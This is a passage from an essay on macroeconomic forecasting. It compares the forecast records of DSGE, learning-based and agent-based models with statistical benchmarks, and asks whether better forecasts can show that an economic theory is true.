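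Thirty years later, *Information Content of DSGE Forecasts* (Fair, 2018) applied the same test to four sets of DSGE forecasts, which Fair collected from the people who had made them. He compared them with equations that use only past values, not with his own model. The price level had one equation, an autoregression on the last four quarters, and GDP had ten, one for each component. The table gives the weights for forecasts about a year ahead, and an asterisk marks those statistically distinguishable from zero.

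| Forecast period | GDP: DSGE | GDP: past values | Prices: DSGE | Prices: past values |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1984–2002 | 0.33* | −0.48 | 0.21 | 0.64* |
| 1994–2008 | 1.01* | −0.21 | −0.62* | 0.97* |
| 1992–2010 | 0.92* | 0.23 | −0.37 | about 1* |
| 1992–2016 (New York Fed) | 1.08* | −0.04 | 0.01 | 0.55* |

The DSGE forecasts of GDP contain information that the past values lack, and the past values add essentially nothing. The reverse is true for prices. In two of the sets, the DSGE price forecasts get a negative weight, so a forecaster who already had the autoregression should have adjusted the prediction away from the DSGE forecast. Cooper had found the same weakness in the Keynesian models of the 1960s, which predicted nearly every price index less accurately than the autoregression did.

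The GDP result is impressive partly because Fair, who found it, had spent years criticizing DSGE models. He wrote that the finding might surprise a critic, and that the puzzle was why such tight theoretical restrictions should improve forecasts. The test is evidence that the models' forecasting skill comes partly from something other than their heavy use of past values, which a critic might have guessed was the only source.

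This evidence is weaker than four sets of forecasts suggest, because all four came from the Smets-Wouters model or a close relative of it and cover overlapping periods. They are closer to one and a half independent tests than to four. In the set from 1984 to 2002, the two kinds of forecast together explain only 8 percent of the variation in growth over a year. The New York Fed's investment forecasts added nothing to what past values predicted two and four quarters ahead, so its model must have forecast total output better than one of its main parts.

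Fair also raised the problem of hindsight, since modellers fix some parameters in advance and may have picked values that suited the later data. The New York Fed had added financial markets to its model, a change many economists favoured because of the 2008 crisis, and the test period includes 2008. For the years when the Federal Reserve's rate was stuck at zero, the New York Fed's modellers also fed in professional forecasters' expectations for interest rates and inflation.

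The test also can't answer the main question, because it compares a rational-expectations model with a benchmark that uses no economic theory. It can't show whether Fair's aggregate model, with its equations for housing and imports and its wealth effects, would have received a positive weight next to the DSGE forecasts, or whether the DSGE forecasts would have kept theirs. Fair already had the data he needed for the DSGE half of that comparison, so it is a pity that he did not run it.

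### Good scores in quiet years

In *Judging the DSGE Model by Its Forecast*, Edge, Gürkaynak and Kısacıkoğlu (2016) found that the standard DSGE model had a lower RMSE than both statistical forecasts and forecasts based on human judgement, but that its forecasts were still very poor in absolute terms. Both can be true because their comparison covers the Great Moderation, the period from the mid-1980s to 2007 when American output and inflation were unusually steady.

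In a stable period such as the Great Moderation, growth varies around its average in ways that hardly anyone can predict. Suppose it averages 3 percent, with random fluctuations of about 1 point. A forecaster who always predicts 3 percent has a root-mean-square error (RMSE) of about 1 point. One who predicts 2.5 percent in some periods and 3.7 in others, without being able to predict the fluctuations, has a higher RMSE. The most accurate forecasts are therefore those that vary least around the average. Forecasts from DSGE models tend to vary little, because the models' equations pull the economy back towards steady growth. Edge and colleagues argue for this reason that average accuracy during the Great Moderation is a bad way to judge whether a model is valid.

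Rochelle Edge worked at the Federal Reserve Board and had helped build one of its DSGE models, so this conclusion went against her interests, just as Fair's went against his. I trust these two findings more than those in which a model's owner reports that it forecast best.

The choice of statistical benchmark also matters. Many studies compared DSGE models with vector autoregressions (VARs), which forecast each variable from the past values of all the variables. A VAR with seven variables and two past quarters of each has 15 coefficients per equation, including a constant, or 105 in all, often estimated from about a hundred quarters of data. A system that large will fit a lot of noise unless the economist constrains its coefficients, so beating it is less of an achievement than beating a single autoregression with five coefficients.

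### The New York Fed's model since 2011

Forecasts recorded before the outcome is known are the best protection against hindsight. Staff at the Federal Reserve Bank of New York have run a DSGE model eight times a year since 2011 and published its forecasts since 2014. The model adds banking and credit to the Smets-Wouters design. *The NY Fed DSGE model* (Del Negro, Dogra and colleagues 2023), written by people who run the model, compares its record up to the middle of 2023 with two averages of professional forecasters, the Blue Chip consensus and the median of the Survey of Professional Forecasters.

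Before the pandemic, the model's forecasts of output growth were about as accurate as the professionals', and its inflation forecasts were slightly worse. That is a respectable result, because the professionals' forecasts were averages, which are usually more accurate than any single forecast, and the model's forecasts were always older. In the comparison with the Survey, the professionals nearly always had one more quarter of data. In the first half of the 2010s, the model's growth forecasts were persistently lower than the professionals', and they were often right because the economy recovered slowly from the financial crisis. The same weak outlook made the model's inflation forecasts too low.

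After the pandemic began, typical errors in forecasting both growth and inflation at least doubled for the model and the professionals, except at very short horizons. The comparison excludes the two most volatile quarters of 2020, when a few weeks' difference in timing mattered more than anything else. A Blue Chip forecast from early April 2020 would have been compared with a model forecast from late January, before the lockdowns. From late 2020 to mid-2023, the model was less accurate than the professionals on growth at long horizons and much less accurate on inflation.

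Del Negro and colleagues review the model's forecast record at four dates and describe its "few successes and many failures".

In June 2020 the model's forecasters had to decide what sort of shock a lockdown was. They added temporary disturbances to the model and ran three scenarios, giving 65 percent weight to a temporary lockdown, 10 percent to a lockdown followed by an ordinary recession, and 25 percent to a long shortage of demand. The forecast underestimated how fast the economy would recover. It also put inflation further below the Federal Reserve's target than other forecasts did, partly because of the weight on the gloomier scenarios.

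In December 2021, with inflation already high, the model attributed nearly all of the rise to cost-push shocks, which are jumps in firms' costs or markups that do not come from demand. These shocks had faded quickly in its past data, so it forecast that inflation would too. The Survey's forecast was similar and just as wrong. The model did better on growth, forecasting a weaker 2022 than professional forecasters or Federal Reserve officials expected. Two explanations have been suggested for the inflation error. This batch of cost shocks may have lasted longer than earlier ones, or the model may have failed because it treats all households as one. It therefore cannot show what happens when the government sends money to the people most likely to spend it, a limitation that a traditional Keynesian would have pointed out.

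In this case the two kinds of model also disagree about how the economy works. In the New York Fed's model, a cost shock that hits while interest rates are stuck at zero stimulates demand, because higher inflation makes borrowing cheaper in real terms. In Fair's model, a cost shock reduces demand, because wages and the value of people's savings lag behind prices. A central bank that believed the first model would raise interest rates more than one that believed the second.

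In June 2022 the model forecast a fall in economic activity that never came. Lawrence Summers made the same mistake using a Phillips curve, although the model has rational expectations and his calculation did not need them. The model's inflation forecast was again too low, and so were professional forecasters' predictions. The authors attribute the economy's resilience to better productivity and above all to credit, which stayed easier than the model had predicted after such large rises in interest rates.

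The staff adjusted the model during these years more than its theory would imply. At the end of 2020 they replaced its rule for how the Federal Reserve sets interest rates, because the Fed had announced a new strategy of letting inflation run above target to make up for past shortfalls. With fully rational expectations, people in the model would have reacted to the new strategy at once and by too much. So the staff had them form expectations from a mixture of the old and new rules, and shifted the mixture gradually. They also took current-quarter growth from the Survey of Professional Forecasters and future interest rates from a survey of bond dealers.

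These repairs are sensible, but they closely resemble the add-factors of the big Keynesian models. If hand adjustments counted against those models, they should count against this one too. Part of the credit for its growth forecasts also belongs to the professionals whose forecasts the staff fed into it.

The authors gave the model a "passing grade". The last forecast in their paper, from December 2023, was that growth would fall below trend in 2024 and inflation would decline towards 2 percent over time. Consumer price inflation was still above 2 percent a year later, although the consumer price index usually shows a little more inflation than the index the model forecasts.

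## Forecasts from models without rational expectations

Fair's model and the DSGE model it beat differ in dozens of ways, including how they treat imports, cars and household wealth, so comparing their forecasts can't show whether rational expectations made the DSGE model less accurate. A cleaner test keeps the other equations and changes only how people in the model form expectations. Economists have run this test mainly on the Smets-Wouters model and its relatives. Dropping rational expectations nearly always improves the fit to past data, but it improves forecasts only for some variables and horizons, and the studies disagree about which.

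### People who learn from simple rules

Under rational expectations, the households and firms in the Smets-Wouters model know its equations and can see the shocks that hit it. *Learning in a Medium-Scale DSGE Model* (Slobodyan and Wouters, 2012) drops this assumption. In a 2008 draft of the paper, *Estimating a medium–scale DSGE model with expectations based on small forecasting models*, people forecast each variable with five small rules. The smallest uses only the variable's own last value, and the largest adds the latest interest rate, inflation and output. Every quarter, people compare each rule's forecast with what happened and adjust its coefficients by a fraction of the error. Then they average the five forecasts and act on the result. They come to expect high inflation to last during the 1970s, and this expectation gradually fades after Volcker's disinflation.

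Hommes, Mavromatis and colleagues (2022), in *Behavioral Learning Equilibria in New Keynesian Models*, tried a simpler version on US data. People in the model forecast each variable from its last known value, its average, and the share of any deviation from that average that carries over to the next quarter. For inflation, the estimated share is 0.74. If inflation was 4 points above average last quarter and this quarter's figure isn't out yet, people expect it to be 0.74² × 4, or 2.2, points above average next quarter. For three years after the last known figure, they expect about 0.1 points above average.

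The modellers find the 0.74 by starting with a guess, working out how persistent inflation would be if people believed it, using that figure as the new belief, and repeating until belief and outcome agree. The result can be far from rational expectations. In a small New Keynesian model where the shocks have a persistence of 0.5, output and inflation also have a persistence of 0.5 under rational expectations. Under the simple rules, output's persistence is 0.90 and inflation's is 0.96. Because people expect inflation to last, they set prices in a way that makes it last.

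Both teams scored the models by how probable they make the past data, a measure that penalises unnecessary parameters. On US data from 1966 to 2004, Slobodyan and Wouters's score rose from −926 with rational expectations to −909 with learning. The scores are logarithms, so the data are about 24 million times as probable under learning. Most of the gain came from the simple rules themselves, because the score was already −916 when people in the model used the rules without updating them.

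Hommes and colleagues' simplest rules make the data from 1966 to 2007 about 7 million times as probable as rational expectations do. This large ratio builds up from small differences over 168 quarters, with the rules making a typical quarter's figures only about 10 percent more probable.

### Whether the better fit produced better forecasts

Hommes and colleagues then estimated each model on 20 years of data, forecast up to three years ahead, moved the 20-year window forward by a quarter and repeated this until the data ended in 2007. The table gives the percentage by which the simplest rules reduced the rational-expectations model's RMSE. A negative figure means they increased it.

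| Quarters ahead | 1 | 2 | 4 | 8 | 12 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Output growth | 0 | −3 | 1 | 11 | 7 |
| Inflation | 18 | 27 | 34 | −6 | −32 |
| Interest rate | 23 | 31 | 30 | 8 | −13 |
| Combined score, seven variables | 12 | 14 | 17 | 0 | −7 |

Without rational expectations, the error in forecasting inflation fell by one-third a year ahead but rose by about as much three years ahead, and both changes are large. The researchers think that the tight links that rational expectations impose between variables help at long horizons. Slobodyan and Wouters had also found gains at short horizons and losses at long ones.

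The gains also depend on what replaces rational expectations. In one version, people know which variables matter, including the shocks, and must learn only the coefficients. This version is closer to rational expectations than the simple rules are, but its inflation forecasts were worse than the rational model's at every horizon, and 91 percent worse at three years.

These tests used revised data. Warne's *DSGE model forecasting* (2023) reports a real-time test for the euro area, with data from 2001 to 2019 and a later model by Galí, Smets and Wouters. The version with learning fitted the past better in every vintage of the data, but the rational-expectations version usually forecast GDP growth better, and also growth and inflation jointly. For inflation alone, the rational-expectations version forecast better in the nearer quarters and the learning version in the more distant ones, the reverse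 of the American result.

Two other comparisons also found no consistent advantage for models without rational expectations. *Expectation Formation and Monetary DSGE Models*, a 2012 paper, found that learning improved forecasts one quarter ahead, but rational expectations did better at a year or more. Holtemoeller and Schult (2018) found that neither adaptive learning nor adding financial markets systematically improved the forecasts of simple models, although financial markets helped during financial crises. They found that sticky prices and wages, the Keynesian part of a New Keynesian model, did improve forecasts systematically.

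Models fit past data better without rational expectations, according to all the studies that checked fit. They perhaps also forecast the next few quarters better. This forecasting result holds for the United States between 1987 and 2007, when inflation was mostly low, but Warne's real-time results are a reason not to extend it to other places without a test.

### Optimists and pessimists

People in De Grauwe's models switch between an optimistic and a pessimistic forecast of output according to which has done better lately. In the standard formula, the share of optimists is

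$$\text{share} = \frac{e^{-\gamma S_o}}{e^{-\gamma S_o} + e^{-\gamma S_p}}$$

Here S is each rule's average squared error, with recent errors counting most, and γ measures how readily people switch.

Suppose optimists forecast output 2 points above normal, pessimists forecast 2 points below, and output has been exactly normal. Both rules have been wrong by 2, so both averages are 4, and half the people follow each rule. The market as a whole expects normal output. Now output comes in 1 point above normal. The optimists' squared error is 1 and the pessimists' is 9. If the latest quarter counts for half of the average, the averages become 2.5 and 6.5. With γ at 0.25, the share of optimists is

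$$\frac{e^{-0.625}}{e^{-0.625} + e^{-1.625}} = \frac{0.535}{0.535 + 0.197} = 0.73$$

The market forecast for output is now 0.73 × 2 − 0.27 × 2, or about 0.9 points above normal. One good quarter has moved expectations from neutral to mildly optimistic. If γ had been 1, 98 percent would have become optimists and the market forecast would have been 1.9 points above normal.

De Grauwe's evidence is that such a model generates realistic waves of boom and slump. Fitting this general pattern is a weak test for a forecaster, who needs to know when the mood will turn. In the example, the forecast more than doubles when γ rises from 0.25 to 1, and γ is hard to observe.

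Slobodyan and Wouters put a version of switching into an estimated model. Instead of averaging their five rules equally, people in the model gave more weight to the rules with better records, using a similar exponential formula. After 100 quarters, if two rules have the same number of coefficients and one has an average squared error 2 percent smaller, that rule gets 73 percent of their combined weight. Switching did not help, as its best score was −910, against −909 with equal weights. The five rules gave similar forecasts, so people had little to gain by choosing between them. De Grauwe's optimistic and pessimistic rules differ much more, so this result doesn't refute his model, but it leaves switching with much less forecasting evidence in its favor than learning has.

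### Simulating every firm in Austria

An agent-based model is a computer simulation of individual firms and people who follow rules of thumb, and the modeller adds up what they do. It has no rational expectations, no optimising households and no equation for the whole economy. According to the survey *Data-Driven Economic Agent-Based Models* (2024), a model by Bergmann in 1974 fitted US statistics for 1967 to 1970, but agent-based modellers made little use of real data again until recently.

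The most influential recent example is Poledna, Miess and colleagues (2023), in *Economic forecasting with an agent-based model*, which simulates Austria at full scale, with one agent for each of its 8.8 million people and each of its registered businesses. Every simulated quarter runs in the same order:

1. Firms and households forecast output and inflation with the same kind of simple rule as in Hommes and colleagues' study, and they re-estimate the rule as new figures arrive.
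2. Firms use these forecasts to set prices and decide how much to produce. They apply for loans and hire workers.
3. Buyers visit firms at random, though they are more likely to visit large or cheap ones. They spend up to their budgets or until the firms they visit run out of stock.
4. Everybody's accounts are brought up to date, and firms with debts larger than their assets go bankrupt.

Bankruptcies cost suppliers and workers income and can make banks cut lending, so financial trouble can spread. The researchers run the simulation 500 times with different random draws and use the average as the forecast.

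They made forecasts from 39 starting points between 2010 and 2019 and compared them with those of a Smets-Wouters-style DSGE model for Austria and the euro area. The table gives the RMSE for the level of real GDP, in percent.

| Quarters ahead | 1 | 4 | 8 | 12 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Autoregression | 0.52 | 1.26 | 2.12 | 2.89 |
| VAR | 0.45 | 1.78 | 4.06 | 5.83 |
| DSGE model | 0.51 | 1.36 | 2.16 | 2.78 |
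| Agent-based model | 0.51 | 1.33 | 2.19 | 2.97 |

The agent-based model's error three years ahead is 49 percent smaller than the VAR's but 3 percent larger than that of a one-line autoregression, so the first comparison mainly shows that the VAR forecast poorly. The 49 percent gain also isn't statistically distinguishable from zero. Three-year forecasts made in successive quarters cover mostly the same years, so the decade contains only about three separate tests.

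Neither model was consistently better at forecasting the other variables. The DSGE model's inflation forecasts were about 10 percent worse than the autoregression's a year ahead, while the agent-based model's were 1.5 percent better. The DSGE model's error for the interest rate was three times the autoregression's, perhaps because rates were stuck near zero. For household consumption, the DSGE model had a smaller error than the agent-based model at every horizon, and its error was as much as 49 percent below the autoregression's, though the test was again too weak to rule out chance.

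The researchers also gave the models the actual paths of exports and imports, and gave the agent-based model the path of government purchases. Three years ahead, the DSGE model's error for GDP was 33 percent smaller than that of an autoregression given similar data, and the agent-based model's was 12 percent smaller. Only the DSGE model's gain was statistically significant. Its consumption forecasts became far worse, which the researchers attribute to how they had to force the model to match the trade figures.

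A 2020 working paper by three of the researchers, *Economic Forecasting with an Agent-Based Model*, said the model could "significantly outperform" VAR and DSGE models in the long run. The published article says only that the model can compete with them, which is what the results support.

The model probably forecasts about as well as the autoregression because its firms use an autoregression themselves to decide how much to produce. Output is so persistent that their rule is close to expecting the usual growth, and they produce the growth they expect unless something prevents it. The forecast for total GDP therefore largely reflects their rule. The millions of agents add detail, which lets the model forecast individual industries, though with mixed results. It did better than a VAR for construction but much worse for real estate, where its error three years ahead was 3.7 times as large.

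The test also used revised data. Austria's tables of what each industry buys from the others appear four or five years late, so nobody could have made these forecasts at the time.

Central banks have taken up the approach anyway. *Macroeconomic Forecasting from Input-Output Tables Alone* (2026) lists a Bank of Canada model and the Bank of Italy's software among the descendants of the Austrian model. The software's own paper, *BeforeIT.jl* (2025), again describes the Austrian model's short-term forecasts as competitive with those of VAR and DSGE models. *Forecasting Macroeconomic Dynamics using a Calibrated Data-Driven Agent-based Model* (Wiese, Kaszowska-Mojsa and colleagues, 2024) adds housing markets and unequal incomes and extends the model to all 38 OECD countries, which allows far more separate tests than Austria alone.

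The boldest claim is about crises. In *Forecasting economic crises*, Hommes and Poledna (2026) applied a model of the euro area to the 2008 crash, the sovereign debt crisis and Covid. They argue that economists usually solve DSGE models by approximating them near a steady state, which removes the feedback through which a crisis grows. The argument is plausible, and average scores from the calm 2010s would not reveal this problem. But they built their model after all three crises were over, so it has the same hindsight problem as the financial additions to the New York Fed's model.

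### Do extra parameters explain the gains?

Defenders of rational expectations have long worried that dropping the assumption lets a modeller choose how people's expectations are wrong, a choice rational expectations rules out, and so fit anything. Poledna and colleagues quote Christopher Sims's phrase for this problem, the "wilderness of bounded rationality".

The worry about extra parameters is mostly misplaced for learning models. Hommes and colleagues' simplest rules add no free parameters, because the model determines the coefficients, and their learning versions add only the speed of learning. Slobodyan and Wouters's version can even have fewer parameters than the rational-expectations model, which needs long-lasting price and wage shocks to match the persistence of inflation. With learning, people's beliefs supply that persistence. When Slobodyan and Wouters assumed that the shocks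 did not last at all, the score stayed at −909. This assumption removed four parameters, while learning had added three.

Modellers still have some freedom in choosing the rule. All eight learning versions in Slobodyan and Wouters's draft fit better than rational expectations, with scores from −917 to −909, so the gain in fit does not depend on choosing a particular version. But forecasts are more sensitive to the choice. In Hommes and colleagues' study, the change in the error for inflation a year ahead ranges from 34 percent better to 21 percent worse, depending on which rule people use. A modeller who tried several rules and published only the best result would exaggerate the gain.

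Switching models are more open to the objection because they add parameters for the gap between the two rules, the length of people's memories and their readiness to switch. The example above shows how much the readiness to switch matters.

The agent-based model has by far the most parameters, but its builders did not tune them to fit GDP. They took tax rates from government accounts, the number of firms from business registers, and each industry's purchases from published tables. They could not take the rules of thumb, such as how a buyer chooses a shop, from such sources. The out-of-sample test is also a good defence against the charge of fitting noise. The model did not forecast GDP better than a rule with a couple of coefficients, so there is no gain to attribute to the extra parameters.

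### Do confidence surveys show moods at work?

Surveys of how people feel about the economy help predict it, as they should if moods drive it, but economists disagree about why. Some think people spend more or less because of changes in mood that nothing else has caused. Olivier Blanchard suggested that a lasting wave of such pessimism caused the American recession of 1990 and 1991. Others think households get early news of how the economy will do, from their employers or their own order books, and their survey answers reflect it.

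The two views imply that after a surprising rise in confidence, spending should rise and then fall back if the optimism has nothing behind it, but activity should stay higher for years if people have learned that productivity is going to improve. Barsky and Sims (2009), in *Information, Animal Spirits, and the Meaning of Innovations in Consumer Confidence*, compared the paths in US data with those from a New Keynesian model and found little evidence that moods have much effect. In the published version, Barsky and Sims (2012) conclude that news, moods and noise all move confidence, but that news accounts for nearly all of the link between confidence and later activity. Choi, Jeong and colleagues (2023), in *News or Animal Spirits?*, confirmed the main finding after adding the Great Recession, the years of near-zero interest rates, and data for individual US states.

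This is good evidence against the idea that confidence surveys predict activity because they capture moods. It also fits rational expectations, since people who act on early news behave much as Muth assumed. But Barsky and Sims separate news from moods with a model in which people have rational expectations, so their method is poorly suited to detecting moods of De Grauwe's kind, where optimism grows because optimistic forecasts have recently been right. Another limit is that the surveys ask consumers, while Keynes wrote about the people who decide whether to build a railway or open a copper mine, whose views of the economy may have little to do with those of households.

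## Does better forecasting show that a theory is right?

The fifth premise of the track-record argument is that if one of these models had clearly forecast better than the others, in real time and for decades, its theory would probably be the truer one. This is less obvious than it sounds, because the accurate part of a macroeconomic model may have little to do with its theory, and a good theory can forecast badly.

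### Friedman's criterion

Milton Friedman made the best-known case for judging a theory by its predictions in *The Methodology of Positive Economics* (1953). Critics had long complained that economists unrealistically treat a person as "a lightning calculator of pleasures and pains". Friedman replied that this complaint is irrelevant unless the critic can offer a theory that predicts better over as wide a range of phenomena. In his example, an expert billiard player may know no physics, but an observer can predict his shots well by assuming that he solves the equations of motion.

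By Friedman's criterion, a model should be judged by its predictions, not by how realistic its assumptions are. This protects rational expectations from its most common criticism, that households do not solve a model like Smets-Wouters. It also means that De Grauwe's model gets no credit for having optimists and pessimists who sound more like real people.

But Friedman judged a theory only by its predictions of the phenomena it was designed to explain. These predictions can be about past events, if the person making them does not know the outcome. He also thought that the task of economics was to predict the consequences of a change in circumstances. The main test of a theory of how monetary policy affects inflation should therefore come when monetary policy changes. Forecasting next quarter's GDP is a much poorer test of that theory, because GDP also depends on strikes, storms and elections.

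Friedman also conceded that if one hypothesis fits the available evidence, infinitely many others do too. He thought economists would have to choose among them by simplicity and by how many new predictions they suggested. In macroeconomics, some of the theories that economists disagree about fit the evidence equally well.

### Two theories with one forecast

Let y be inflation, measured from its normal level. Firms set prices partly according to the inflation they expect next quarter and partly according to a cost pressure x:

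$$y_t = a\,E_t[y_{t+1}] + x_t, \qquad x_t = r\,x_{t-1} + e_t$$

Here r is the share of the cost pressure that lasts into the next quarter, and e is news that nobody could have predicted. Both a and r lie between zero and one.

With rational expectations, firms know r, so they expect a cost pressure of r·x next quarter, r²·x the quarter after, and so on. Substituting the first equation into itself again and again gives

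$$y_t = x_t + ar\,x_t + a^2r^2\,x_t + \dots = \frac{x_t}{1-ar}$$

This assumes that inflation does not feed on itself without limit. Since y is always the same multiple of x, it must fade at the same rate:

$$y_t = r\,y_{t-1} + \frac{e_t}{1-ar}$$

The equation no longer contains expectations. In a rival theory, firms never look ahead. They raise prices out of habit, by a share r of last quarter's inflation plus a random amount. If the random part has the right size, this theory gives every possible history of inflation exactly the same probability as the first theory does. The two therefore make identical forecasts, and comparing their forecast records could not show which is right, however long the records were.

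If a is 0.5 and r is 0.8, a cost shock of 0.9 points raises inflation by 0.9/0.6, or 1.5 points. Suppose a new policy on energy prices, for example, then makes cost pressures fade much faster, so that r falls to 0.2. Under rational expectations, firms know that the next shock will soon pass, so a shock of the same size raises inflation by only 0.9/0.9, or 1 point. Under the habit theory, it still raises inflation by 1.5 points.

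| Inflation above normal after a 0.9-point cost shock | At once | 1 quarter later | 2 quarters later | 3 quarters later |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both theories, r = 0.8 | 1.5 | 1.2 | 0.96 | 0.77 |
| Rational expectations, r = 0.2 | 1.0 | 0.2 | 0.04 | 0.01 |
| Habit, after the same change | 1.5 | 1.2 | 0.96 | 0.77 |

Measuring the cost pressure directly would not have distinguished the theories before the change. Economists would have found that inflation was always 1.67 times the cost pressure. One who accepted rational expectations would explain that figure with a value of 0.5 for a, and another could say that firms simply pass on 1.67 times the cost pressure.

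The econometrician Hashem Pesaran proved a general version of this in 1981. Chatelain and Ralf (2018) quote his result in *Publish and Perish*: economists cannot distinguish a rational-expectations model from one that uses past values with freely chosen weights unless they know something in advance about the processes behind the outside variables and the random disturbances. Chatelain and Ralf conclude that data "cannot and will never be able to settle" the matter, which goes further than the result because it drops Pesaran's condition. In the example, anyone who knows that r fell from 0.8 to 0.2 can tell the models apart by watching the next shock. This is also why the Lucas critique applies only when policy changes, and why a few years of disinflation can reveal more about expectations than decades of steady policy.

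Models that make identical forecasts can also imply different policies. In *What We Don't Know About the Monetary Transmission Mechanism*, Beyer and Farmer (2008) matched a New Keynesian model with a version of a different theory, in which money affects output because it is useful in production or influences how much people want to work, rather than through slow-moving prices. With suitable parameter values, the two models imply the same behaviour of output, inflation and interest rates as long as the central bank follows one stable rule. But in the simple New Keynesian model, a central bank can rule out self-fulfilling swings in belief by raising its interest rate more than one-for-one with expected inflation, while in the simple version of the other model it has to raise the rate less than one-for-one. Even with unlimited data from that period, an economist could not tell which policy to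 recommend.

To get this match, they had to give the rival model extra lagged terms and change which inflation rate the central bank responds to. Theories developed independently seldom match so closely, and the models in the actual forecasting contests do forecast differently. Slobodyan and Wouters's learning models, for example, fitted better than the version with rational expectations. But the two kinds of model differed much as the theories above do, since the rational-expectations version attributed the persistence of inflation to shocks and the learning models attributed it to people's beliefs. A defender of either theory can usually recover lost accuracy by changing the assumed shocks.

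Other work reduces the problem but does not remove it. *The Identification Problem for Linear Rational Expectations Models* (Al-Sadoon and Zwiernik, 2019) sets out exact conditions under which economists can recover such a model's parameters from data. These conditions help economists who already accept rational expectations choose between such models. *Model Identification and Non-unique Structure* (Hendry, Lu and Mizon, 2001) shows that a model can meet every such condition and still not correspond to the real structure of the economy.

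Chatelain and Ralf would break the tie with Ockham's razor, which favours the theory with fewer parameters. In their inflation example, the backward-looking theory has fewer, but in larger models it may have more. A backward-looking seven-variable VAR with two lags has 105 coefficients, while economists usually estimate about 36 parameters in the Smets-Wouters model. Friedman would have approved of the razor, but simplicity makes a theory easier to use, not necessarily more likely to be true.

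### How often a contest rejects a false model

Real models seldom forecast equally well, so we need to know how strongly a better forecast supports a theory. In a VoxEU column, the economist Patrick Minford explains the reasoning behind most of these comparisons. A solved DSGE model is a VAR whose coefficients must obey restrictions that come from the theory. If the restricted version forecasts better than an unrestricted VAR, the reasoning goes, the theory must have contributed something useful.

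Minford, Xu and Zhou (2015) tested this reasoning by simulation in *How good are out of sample forecasting Tests on DSGE models?* They treated the Smets-Wouters model as true and used it to generate 1,000 artificial histories of 200 quarters each. They then made false models by moving its parameters alternately up and down by a fixed percentage. Each false model and a simple VAR forecast the last 67 quarters of every history. The researchers rejected a model if its error, relative to the VAR's, was larger than the true model's in 95 percent of the histories. For forecasts one year ahead, that meant an error at least 9 percent larger than the VAR's.

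The table gives the percentage of histories in which they rejected each model, judging output growth, inflation and the interest rate together. The last column is for a different test, which uses the whole history and involves no forecasting.

| How far the parameters are off | Contest one year ahead | Contest two years ahead | Test on the whole history |
|---|---|---|---|
| True model | 5.0 | 5.0 | 5.0 |
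| 1 percent | 6.0 | 4.9 | 19.8 |
| 3 percent | 9.4 | 5.2 | 52.1 |
| 7 percent | 22.9 | 6.6 | 99.4 |
| 10 percent | 36.2 | 9.8 | 100.0 |
| 15 percent | 73.8 | 29.5 | 100.0 |
| 20 percent | 99.8 | 90.7 | 100.0 |

The probability that a test rejects a false model is called the test's power. A test on seventeen years of two-year-ahead forecasts rejects a model that is 7 percent false hardly more often than it rejects the true model, probably because each false model's shocks are re-estimated from the data. Where the parameters are wrong, the estimated shocks become larger to make up for the error, and because the shocks persist, projecting them forward corrects much of the forecast. On average, a model that was 7 percent false forecast the next year as accurately as the VAR, so any model less false than that would beat the VAR.

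From these figures we can work out how much a result should change someone's mind. Suppose there are only two candidates, the true model and one that is 7 percent false. Surviving the one-year contest favours the true model by 95 to 77.1, or about 1.2 to 1. Surviving the two-year contest favours it by only 1.02 to 1, which is negligible. Failing the one-year contest favours the false model by 22.9 to 5, or about 4.6 to 1. A failure is therefore stronger evidence than a success, though most papers report successes.

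Giacomini (2015), in *Economic theory and forecasting*, explains that a valid theory may not improve forecasts and that a false restriction may improve them. Suppose that a change in oil prices affects growth with a coefficient of 0.1, but that an economist with a short run of data can estimate the coefficient only to within about 0.3. Wrongly setting the effect to zero produces a squared error of 0.01 from this source, while including the estimated effect produces an expected squared error of 0.09, so the false theory forecasts better.

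The simulation does not measure how well a contest would separate rational expectations from De Grauwe's rules of thumb, because all the false models share the true model's equations and differ only in their parameter values. Few economists would call a theory false because its parameters were 7 percent off, and Friedman certainly would not have. For models 20 percent off, the one-year contest worked almost perfectly. Another limitation is that Minford and his colleagues had developed the test in the last column.

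To test a model by indirect inference, researchers simulate it many times, fit a small vector autoregression to each simulation and to the real data, and check whether the real coefficients look like typical simulated ones. In *Testing DSGE models by indirect inference and other methods*, Le, Meenagh and colleagues compared this test with two others that use the whole sample. They found that all three had substantial power to reject false models, and that indirect inference had far more than the other two.

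The test strongly rejects the Smets-Wouters model as a true description of the real economy, even though the model's joint forecast error a year ahead was about 20 percent smaller than that of a VAR, a benchmark without theory. Minford and his colleagues later found a version with a more competitive sector that passed the test for the Great Moderation. But they had already seen the data from those years, a problem that forecasting contests are meant to avoid. A test that rejects a model more than half the time when it is 3 percent off may also reject every model simple enough to use.

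### Scrambled data

In *Empirical Macroeconomics and DSGE Modeling in Statistical Perspective* (2022), the statisticians Daniel McDonald and Cosma Shalizi ran two experiments on the Smets-Wouters model to find out whether the standard DSGE model captures anything about the economy.

In one test, they fitted the model to US data, used the result to simulate several centuries of an economy in which the model was exactly true, and then estimated the model again from the simulated data. They made estimation easier by starting the computer's search from the correct parameters. They repeated this 100 times, with between 25 and 275 years of data. Forecast errors fell until there was about a century of data, then levelled off slightly above the errors of the model with its true parameters. Many of the parameter estimates remained inaccurate however much data they used. The estimated response of labour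 supply to wages was about 93 percent too low, and the data gave almost no information about how closely wages follow past inflation, which matters a great deal for the cost of disinflation.

McDonald and Shalizi overstate the problem when they call the forecasts dismal. The error was "slightly above" the best possible, and part of it came from random shocks that nobody could forecast. Their result about the parameters is more damaging to the fifth premise. After a century of data, a model with seriously wrong parameters forecast nearly as well as the true model, so its forecasts could not have shown that its account of wages was wrong.

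In the other experiment, they gave the model real data with the labels switched. Its seven series can be assigned wrongly in 5,039 ways. In one of these, the model receives hours worked as "inflation" and investment as "hours worked". They estimated every version on the first 200 quarters and forecast the remaining 51, from 2006 to 2018. If the theory describes how the seven series depend on each other, the version with the correct labels should forecast much better than the others.

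| How they scored the versions | Wrong labels that beat the correct ones |
|---|---|
| Average proportional change in squared forecast error | 38 percent |
| Average squared error relative to how much each series varies | 51 percent |
| Probability the model gave to the outcomes | 8 percent |
| Fit to the first 200 quarters, with a penalty for implausible parameters | None |

On the second measure, where lower is better, the correctly labelled model scored 1.39 and the best wrongly labelled one scored 0.53. Always forecasting each series' average would have scored about 1. McDonald and Shalizi end by rewriting the model's published description to match the version that did best on the third measure. In the rewritten description, output becomes wages, consumption becomes inflation, and households divide their time between working and "inflating".

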